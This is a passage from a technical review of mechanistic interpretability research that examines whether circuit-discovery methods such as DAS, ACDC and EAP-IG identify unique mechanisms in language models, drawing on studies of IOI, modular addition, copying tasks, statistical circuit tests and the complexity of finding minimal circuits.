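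An MLP block can contain many such directions. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues even replaced the block's weights with random ones and found a direction with a stronger effect. As with the untrained Pythia models, a successful patch does not show that training put the variable there.

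### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They describe the three-unit network as a case of *multiple abstraction*, in which one network implements the same function in two ways at once.

Rotating the first two units makes their point clearer. The coordinates $p = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ turn the output into

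$$\sqrt{2}\,p - \sqrt{2}\,q + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

Patching $p$ replaces the first $x$ with the source's value, and patching $h_3$ replaces the last. Either change gives the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial in the toy network. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of other components, which usually have different functions.

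Wu and colleagues also claim that the test for illusions rejects $h_3$, the unit that obviously carries the signal. The part of $h_3$'s direction that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch with this vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

This result depends on the vector's length. The original test patches the whole line that the vector spans, which is equivalent to stretching the vector to length 1. The activations then become (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$, and nothing is lost. A footnote in the reply says that stretching would increase the loss, but in this calculation it removes the loss. The "illusory" direction also passes the stretched test, because its readable part lies on the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, which supports the reply's criticism of the test,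 but for a different reason. It can distinguish directions in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs instead of one.

The two sides also interpret the 4.2% differently. Wu and colleagues, who use IIA, conclude that the search found nothing. They point out that if a model barely prefers the right name, a tiny change can remove half of the logit difference. But GPT-2's average logit difference of about 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and removing 46.7% of that difference would lower the ratio to between 6 and 7. That is a real effect, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together could change the answer.

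The reply by Wu and colleagues is more convincing about a second experiment, which tested factual recall. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", again through directions that depended on disconnected parts, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce one answer, so it matches a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

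When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got nearly the same results, with an IIA of 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. Both groups agree on where DAS works. Makelov and colleagues recommend using it on the residual stream, which every earlier component's output has to pass through, and checking the result with other experiments. They also compared their residual-stream direction with one they had calculated separately, based on what the name movers respond to. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This comparison provides evidence that IIA alone cannot, because the second direction was not found by optimising the model's answers.

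### Clocks and pizzas

So far, the competing accounts have all described the same network. Two networks can also get the same answers in different ways, and then each may have its own correct account. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, but with 59 numbers instead of 12.

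Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a network that uses the *clock* algorithm, which places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. This algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues found a second, the *pizza* algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the sum by identifying which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. This needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU.

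The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 and 12 + 1 both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other. It fails completely on exact opposites. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, although the sums are 8 and 10.

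These differences let Zhong and colleagues test which formula fits a trained network. They isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a network with normal attention, the right answer's score depended much less on the distance between the two numbers, as the clock formula predicts.

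They also trained networks with attention partway between uniform and normal. The learned algorithm switched quite sharply from pizza to clock as attention got closer to normal, and in wider networks the switch happened closer to normal attention.

One network can run several copies of an algorithm. The uniform-attention network used six circles with different spacings, so numbers that were opposite on one circle could be close together on another. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six. Describing only one circle would be accurate but would leave out most of what makes the network reliable. Zhong and colleagues think some networks may also be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

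The clock and pizza algorithms don't cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

Measurements on a single network can help decide between clock and pizza because the two formulas predict different scores. With the alignment maps for an untrained Pythia model, by contrast, a good fit is weak evidence of how the model computes anything. At a coarser level, both clock and pizza turn the two inputs into a vector that points at the angle of their sum, then compare that vector with each possible answer. An algorithm with one variable for the sum should therefore match both kinds of network, except on pairs that are nearly opposite in a pizza network. Whether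 clock and pizza count as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the explanation has to include.

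## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Low edge overlap (IoU) between two circuits is poor evidence that they work differently. In the network with two copies feeding an OR, the circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ share nothing and compute the same function. High overlap can also mislead. If information has to pass along a chain of ten edges and a search finds only nine of them, the resulting circuit has 90% overlap with the right one but can't carry the information from one end to the other.

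Hanna and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. For each task, they picked the smallest circuit found with EAP that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit. Its faithfulness was 0% for IOI and 51% for Greater-Than. They conclude that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

But two circuits can also be equally faithful on one set of prompts and still work differently. A stricter way to compare them is to run each circuit on kinds of prompts that were not used to find it.

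### Common words and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes this comparison on its copying task, in which a Pythia model must supply the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so there is no obvious reason for the model to use a different mechanism for each.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 words, with matching word lengths. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. For a fifth condition, the control, they mixed the four bands and drew common words more often. They built three datasets per condition, with freshly drawn words for each, and ran ACDC on every dataset with five models, which gave 75 circuits.

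| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band, but only by 0.013 to 0.032, or 8 to 55 edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges. In the largest model, even two circuits for the same band differ in most of their edges. Someone who ran ACDC once on common words and once on rare words would have seen an overlap of 0.37 and might have concluded that there were two mechanisms, but two runs on the same band would have differed nearly as much.

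*Transfer efficiency* measures whether a circuit's additional edges help only on its own band. The researchers start from the core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions, and add the edges of band $b$. If $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ is the resulting gain in accuracy on condition $b'$, then

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over the other conditions } b'}{\Delta_{b \to b}}.$$

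A value of 1 means that the edges help equally on all bands, and 0 means that on average they help only on their own. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, which gives a value of 0.97. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by about one point.

The paper describes the added edges as those found in one condition only, but its numbers don't fit that description. In the largest model, the core scores 12.4% and the whole circuit 87.9%, so the 75.6-point gain from the added edges is the entire difference, up to rounding. The same is true of the other four models. Elsewhere the paper reports that edges found in a single condition add almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the core, including edges that also appear in two or three other bands, and we would expect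 those shared edges to help on other bands. So the 81% to 97% is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but not that the edges found in only one band are generic.

Transfer was also asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. The gap was 5 to 14 points in the other models. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since in all but the smallest model the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. That is compatible with a single mechanism, but it means a common-word circuit can't fully replace a rare-word one.

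Circuits also did 1.6 to 2.9 points better on their own band, a statistically significant difference in every model. The researchers suspect that resample ablation causes this advantage, because it disappeared under zero ablation. But under zero ablation the three largest models could hardly do the task, so an advantage could not have shown up. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant, yet in those three models it was two to four times as large as under resample ablation. It is therefore still unclear whether the small advantage is real.

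### What the 75 circuits share

The core's share of the circuit's accuracy falls from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, which could suggest that larger models specialise more. When the researchers relaxed the rule to keep every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, these edges closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in the four larger models.

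Chance alone could produce this pattern. Suppose ACDC has an independent 80% chance of finding each useful edge in each condition. Then a strict intersection of all five conditions would keep only 33% of the useful edges, while a rule that requires an edge to appear in at least three would keep 94%.

The core also contains the parts we would expect for copying. *Previous-token heads* mark each word with the word before it, and *induction heads* use these marks to find where the current word occurred earlier and copy what followed. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head are in the core. This is better evidence for one mechanism than transfer is, because it concerns the steps of the computation and not only its results.

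Interchange interventions gave a similar result. The researchers ran a model on two prompts from different bands, replaced the residual stream at the last position of one run with that of the other, and checked whether the model now gave the other prompt's word. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, almost exactly as often as for two prompts from the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was one of the last few in each model. By then the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the model stores its answer in the same format for common and rare words, but two different mechanisms could both produce answers in that format.

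Word frequency does affect how late the model's final answer emerges. When the researchers decoded each layer's residual stream as if it were the last layer's, the answer appeared 78% to 90% of the way through the model for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. They don't know what causes the delay. It also appeared when they ran only the circuits, so it doesn't require a separate circuit for rare words.

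Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so the edges outside a circuit don't contain a second, independent copying mechanism. The researchers claim only that ACDC picks from many interchangeable sets of edges.

### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

Finding no difference means little if the tests cannot detect one, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue word at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. After another cue, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers harmed only copying, while disabling the MLP blocks there harmed only the memorised answers, so these six models used different parts for the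 two rules.

The researchers ran ACDC and the transfer tests on those six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. On the other rule's prompts, the circuits scored 58%, where guessing gives 50%, and transfer efficiency was −6%.

The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in an easy case where one rule depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. That is about as clear a separation as a transformer allows. Two mechanisms that shared most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

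The researchers also repeated the transfer tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" for a subject when a noun of the opposite number stands closer to the verb. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% over three bands with matching word lengths. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. This fits the idea that circuit size caused the asymmetry in the copying task.

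*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* states two limits on its negative result. The copying experiment could have missed a small advantage, because it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. It also couldn't detect differences finer than an edge. ACDC keeps or drops each edge at all token positions at once, so it would miss rare and common words using the same edge at different positions. It would also miss them using different features inside the same head.

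### The same steps in different heads

Tigges and colleagues found that a mechanism can persist during training while the heads that implement it change. They examined checkpoints of Pythia models across 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The head that contributed most to continuing sequences, such as following "11" with "12", lost that role late in training as another head took over. The models' performance barely changed during these shifts.

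To check whether the IOI algorithm had changed, they worked out its steps in the finished model and measured how much of the model's behaviour each step accounted for at earlier checkpoints. In one step, for example, certain heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. To measure this step, they disabled those heads' influence on the name movers and divided the effect by that of disabling every earlier head's influence on the name movers. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed stable, with no sharp shift when heads changed roles. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The same steps also accounted for much of the behaviour in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

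A share of 50% leaves room for other processes. The tests also check only for the steps of the final algorithm, so they could miss an additional method that the model used early and later dropped. Tigge​s and colleagues warn that harder tasks may permit more varied algorithms, and that all their models come from one family.

Heads of the same type can also affect a task differently in different models. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads such as 10.7 work against the right answer on IOI, but in Pythia they help. Both names already have high scores when these heads run in Pythia, and the heads lower the score of the name mentioned more often. Head 10.7 probably does the same in the three-edge circuit, so a computation that may be an artefact of masking in GPT-2 small is part of the normal mechanism in Pythia.

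### Different mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite mistake is to assume that one circuit contains one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how easily this happens. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on two unrelated tasks: addition, and a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and must say what a given box contains. They then searched again on an equal mix of the two datasets. Each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges as ranked by EAP-IG.

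| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed data does both tasks as well as the specialised circuits do. Of its edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. It is mostly a union of the two circuits, which could not be inferred from its faithfulness scores.

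A single task may include prompts that a model handles in different ways. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, difficulty or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
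| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Copying transferred in every case, but on IOI both circuits transferred in only 3 of 21 pairs. Copying is also the main task in the Pythia study, so the finding that many circuits share one mechanism may depend a good deal on the choice of task.

Some of the failures in these counts may be small, because Rai and colleagues recorded a failure whenever a circuit fell short by more than sampling noise. The circuits are also imperfect. On boxes, the circuit from mixed data scored 0.70 and the specialised one scored 0.60, so the specialised circuit must have lacked some useful edges. A circuit like that can fail on another variant because it is incomplete, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both variants.

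The largest failures are hard to explain this way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first box in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Transfer and overlap both declined gradually as the positions got further apart, so there is no obvious point where one mechanism replaces another.

Overlap was again a weak guide to whether a pair transferred. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

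Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over prompts by tracing a circuit for each prompt separately. Their method, ACC++, asks why each head attends where it does. Before normalisation, the attention score that a head at position $d$ gives to position $s$ is

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s),$$

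where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits the score into separate channels, each with its own pair of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$. What one earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate *signal*. The method removes the most influential signals until the head no longer attends to $s$, then repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

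On IOI, the circuits for single prompts fall into distinct clusters. The clusters depend strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and they depend on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads receive different signals in different clusters, and Franco and colleagues interpret these as different mechanisms for identifying the right name. When given the task in four languages, models reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

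These traces come from running the intact model, so the mechanisms can't be artefacts of disabling most of it. But different signals don't necessarily mean different algorithms. For example, a head could receive "the first name is repeated" on one prompt and "the second name is repeated" on another as two values of one variable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster works on prompts from another.

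De Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the published IOI circuit fails on some ordinary prompts. This fits the model having several mechanisms, because a circuit averaged over many prompts may omit a mechanism that the model uses on only a few of them. It would also fit the model having a single mechanism, with some of its edges missing from the published circuit.

### Components look too similar, neurons too different

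Whether two circuits look alike also depends on the size of their units. Li and Subramani found circuits for individual prompts, first using whole heads and MLP blocks as units and then using single MLP neurons. Both times, they kept the top 10% of units for each prompt and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half its prompts.

With whole components and EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit, but with neurons it covered 3.9%. A model therefore seems to handle all the prompts of a task in much the same way when we compare components, but to handle each one differently when we compare neurons.

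In the comparison between tasks, by contrast, neuron circuits were more task-specific than component circuits. Li and Subramani removed a task's own circuit, then each of the other tasks' circuits, and compared the damage. Removing the task's own component circuit did only 0.7 points more damage on average than removing another task's. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. IOI was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy.

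Much of this overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Smaller units alone don't solve the problem. Li and Subramani also tried the features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable parts. In Gemma-2-2B, these features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts for the same task.

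They repeated the search with a second attribution method, relevance patching. The component circuits it found overlapped by only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who compared circuits from two papers by overlap could therefore learn more about the search methods than about the tasks.

### Scoring every circuit on every condition

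The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to find circuits separately for each condition and score every circuit on every condition. Each test should use the same metric and ablation, and leave only the circuit's selected edges intact. The searches need to be separate because a circuit found on mixed data can score well on every condition by combining mechanisms. Each condition also needs several searches on fresh data. If two circuits for the same condition fail on each other's prompts, the search is unreliable, and a failure between conditions would not be evidence of different mechanisms.

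If two reliable circuits each fail on the other's condition, the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two conditions. If only one circuit works on both, it may contain the other's mechanism plus something more, and researchers can check whether the additional edges help on both conditions or only on one. But a larger circuit may transfer better simply because it leaves less out.

A researcher also has to know which conditions to compare. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the edges that EAP-IG scores highly on each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This separated the prompts well for all seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly divided the variants between them, compared with two pairs when prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, their groups were not consistently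 better than random ones. It is sensible that they treat the groups as hypotheses, because the edges that matter most can differ between prompts even when the mechanism is the same.

Transfer in both directions is the hardest result to interpret. It shows that each circuit is sufficient for both conditions, but the two circuits could still implement different general algorithms. On IOI, one circuit might discard any name that appears twice, while another lowers each name's score in proportion to how often it appears in the prompt. Both output Mary whenever John appears twice and Mary once, regardless of word order or how common the names are. If the prompt mentions John three times and Mary twice, the first has no name left to output, while the second still outputs Mary. Distinguishing the algorithms requires a condition where they give different answers, and the full model's answer there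 is evidence about which one it uses.

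## Which stricter tests narrow the candidates?

Testing on a new kind of prompt can separate explanations that have agreed so far, but sometimes no such prompt exists. The network with two copies feeding an OR has only two possible inputs, and the circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are right on both. In the small XOR networks, even inputs far outside the training data did not single out one circuit. The other option is to keep the same prompts and change something inside the network.

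### Forcing one component at a time

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that interventions on single nodes settle the OR case. It treats a circuit $e$ as a stand-in for the network, and scores it by its average error over a set of questions $q$:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the chance of a wrong output. An ordinary faithfulness test covers only one case, the network's output when no node is forced. The proof adds four more cases, each forcing $A$ or $B$ to 0 or 1. A circuit that leaves out a node holds it at 0, so forcing that node doesn't change the circuit's output.

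| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A = 0 | X | **0** | X | X |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 |
| B = 0 | X | X | **0** | X |
| B = 1 | 1 | **X** | 1 | 1 |

The answers in bold are wrong for some inputs. If $X$ is 1 with probability $p$, then $\{A\}$ is wrong with probability $p$ when $A$ is forced to 0, and with probability $1-p$ when $B$ is forced to 1. With equal weight on the five questions, its average error is $(p + 1 - p)/5 = 1/5$. The same holds for $\{B\}$, so $\{A, B\}$ is the only candidate left that makes no errors. The two questions about $A$ are enough to show this, since one rules out $\{A\}$ and the other rules out $\{B\}$.

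The whole network passes every intervention test, because a circuit is tested by comparing its behavior with the network's. A smaller circuit passes only if the parts it leaves out don't matter under any of the interventions. GPT-2 has attention heads that start to contribute when others fail, so there may be few parts that never matter. Richer interventions could therefore identify a unique circuit that is too large to understand.

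The paper also shows that adding questions can never enlarge the set of *perfect* explanations. But circuits in language models are rarely perfect, and researchers usually accept one whose average error is below some limit. Adding an easy question can then make a bad circuit pass. For example, a circuit with an error of 0.15 on one question fails a limit of 0.1, but it passes if we add a second question that it answers perfectly, because its average error falls to 0.075. Applying the limit to each question separately avoids this.

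The amount of computation depends on how many components we have to change at once. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. Redundant routes in a large network may also depend on the context, and the paper describes finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### Random networks as a control

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis found that activity in a dead salmon predicted the emotions in photographs it was "shown". An interpretability method can make the same kind of mistake by finding a mechanism in a network that has none. To check for this, researchers can build $B$ *null models*, such as copies of the network with random weights, run the same method on each, and calculate

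$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as well as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 null models, the lowest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes rather than circuits. Probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance at every layer. But at no layer did the test distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because the comparison measures how much training adds to what the input already provides. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through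 random layers.

Researchers can address narrower questions with other null models, such as a model with one block reinitialised, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels, or a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these take no more compute to construct than a forward pass, but researchers still have to rerun the method on each one. If the method trains a mask, using 20 null models requires 20 more searches.

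The low-overlap IOI circuits in GPT-2 were not compared with a random network. That control would also have exposed the non-linear alignment maps that matched an IOI algorithm to untrained Pythia models. Without it, researchers can prevent such matches only by restricting the maps. The control can't distinguish $\{A\}$ from $\{B\}$, because both would beat a random network by the same margin.

When several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It also recommends reporting confidence sets or bootstrap results, which take fairly little compute because researchers can reuse stored activations. Since a bootstrap can miss a tie, researchers also have to search for alternatives deliberately.

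### Six known circuits under test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria for a good circuit into three statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. A circuit fails if the data show that its chance of winning is outside the range from 40% to 60%.
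- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: every edge should matter. As a reference, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. An edge of the circuit should matter more than at least 90% of these random additions.

They applied the tests to two circuits that Tracr had compiled into small transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models.

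| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of x's | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating a sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Of the four circuits from trained models, none passed the equivalence test, one passed the independence test, and two passed the minimality test. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, for IOI and Greater-Than, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit without making either circuit much less faithful.

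Some of these failures are weaker evidence against a circuit than they seem. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores very slightly lower on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. The IOI circuit also deliberately includes backup name movers, and we expect removing a backup to change little while the main heads still work.

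In the OR network, this kind of minimality favors the wrong candidates. $\{A, B\}$ fails because removing either copy leaves the output unchanged, while $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ pass. The independence test doesn't help if the score only records whether an answer is right. The network is always right, with or without $\{A\}$. Both scores are therefore constant, and constants are statistically independent, so $\{A\}$ passes even though removing it does no harm.

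Passing the equivalence and independence tests can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a problem, and problems are easier to miss with few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a bad circuit.

Of the four circuits, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Beating these random circuits is easier than it seems, because even a large one can omit edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, the circuit will contain all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

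Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But under resample ablation, though not zero ablation, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. The paper concludes that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, which is a problem for completeness tests that rely on it.

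### Networks with a planted circuit

The Tracr circuits passed all three tests, so it is possible for a circuit to pass them. But Shi and colleagues didn't check whether other circuits in the same networks would pass too. Researchers who plant a circuit know that the network contains that mechanism, but they would have to test every other subset of edges to know that all of them fail.

Even the planted answer depends on the ablation, as in the Tracr model that calculates the fraction of x's. If someone planted the OR network, the reference circuit would include both copies. A search that returned $\{A\}$ would be scored as missing half the circuit, even though $\{A\}$ is perfectly faithful under zero ablation.

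A high score on a benchmark of this kind therefore shows that a method can recover the designer's circuit in that kind of network. This is useful because a method that fails there is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. But there is no reason for a compiler to add backups, so the score is only weak evidence of how the method handles redundancy in GPT-2. A more relevant benchmark would build in several redundant routes and list every circuit that passes, so researchers could check whether a method finds one or all of them.

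A benchmark can also rank search methods by average performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of EAP-IG ranks first on MIB, a 2025 benchmark. Such a ranking helps researchers choose a method, but the top-ranked method may still return one of many equally good circuits.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Another way to narrow the candidates is to accept only the smallest circuit that works. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find such a circuit in a multi-layer perceptron. One of their simplest problems is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that produces the same output as the full network on a single input, where the network, the input and $u$ are given.

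Even this problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem stays hard even for shallow networks. For many of the problems that Adolfi and colleagues studied, approximation is also intractable, whether the goal is a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, a circuit within a fixed ratio of the smallest size, or a circuit that is correct with high probability. They also show that requiring a circuit to work on every input can make the problem harder than requiring it to work on a single input.

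These are worst-case results, so the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network. He and colleagues, for instance, could answer the question for pairs of heads by trying every pair. But for a circuit with hundreds of edges, a search that finds no smaller circuit is very weak evidence that none exists.

Quasi-minimality, which requires only one component that the circuit can't lose, is easy to guarantee. If we add components one by one in any order, some single addition must turn failure into success, because the empty circuit fails and the full network works. Binary search can find such an addition among GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges with about 15 tests. The resulting circuit may still contain thousands of useless edges.

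Adolfi and colleagues also define a *necessary circuit*, which consists of the units that all minimal working circuits share. This avoids having to choose among them, but the necessary circuit may be empty. In the OR network, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ have no node in common, so no node is necessary.

### Proving that a circuit works

Most faithfulness tests use a sample of inputs, and a circuit may fail on inputs very close to them. Hadad and colleagues offer two guarantees that cover continuous ranges instead:

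- *Input robustness*: for every input within a small distance of the sampled ones, the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's.
- *Patching robustness*: on the sampled inputs, the circuit stays within the tolerance whichever activations replace the rest of the network, provided that some input in a given range produces them.

To prove the first, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. For the second, the network and the circuit receive separate inputs, and the network supplies the replacement activations.

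The tests covered four image tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs. When circuits were found by sampling, only 9.5% to 46.5% were robust across the input range, depending on the task. All the circuits found with the verifier were robust, and they were only slightly larger. On the digits, for example, the average size rose from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons. But the average time to find a circuit rose from less than a second to between 3 and 50 minutes. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% were robust to other replacement values, and guaranteeing this robustness took up to 90 minutes on average. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest current models.

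These guarantees apply to one circuit at a time, so several circuits can have them. The six-node XOR network in Hadad and colleagues' paper is an example, although the following calculation is not in the paper. The network outputs $x_2$, and so do 16 of its circuits. The nodes outside each of these circuits always XOR to 0. This remains true if we replace their activations with those from any other input, so all 16 circuits are robust to patching.

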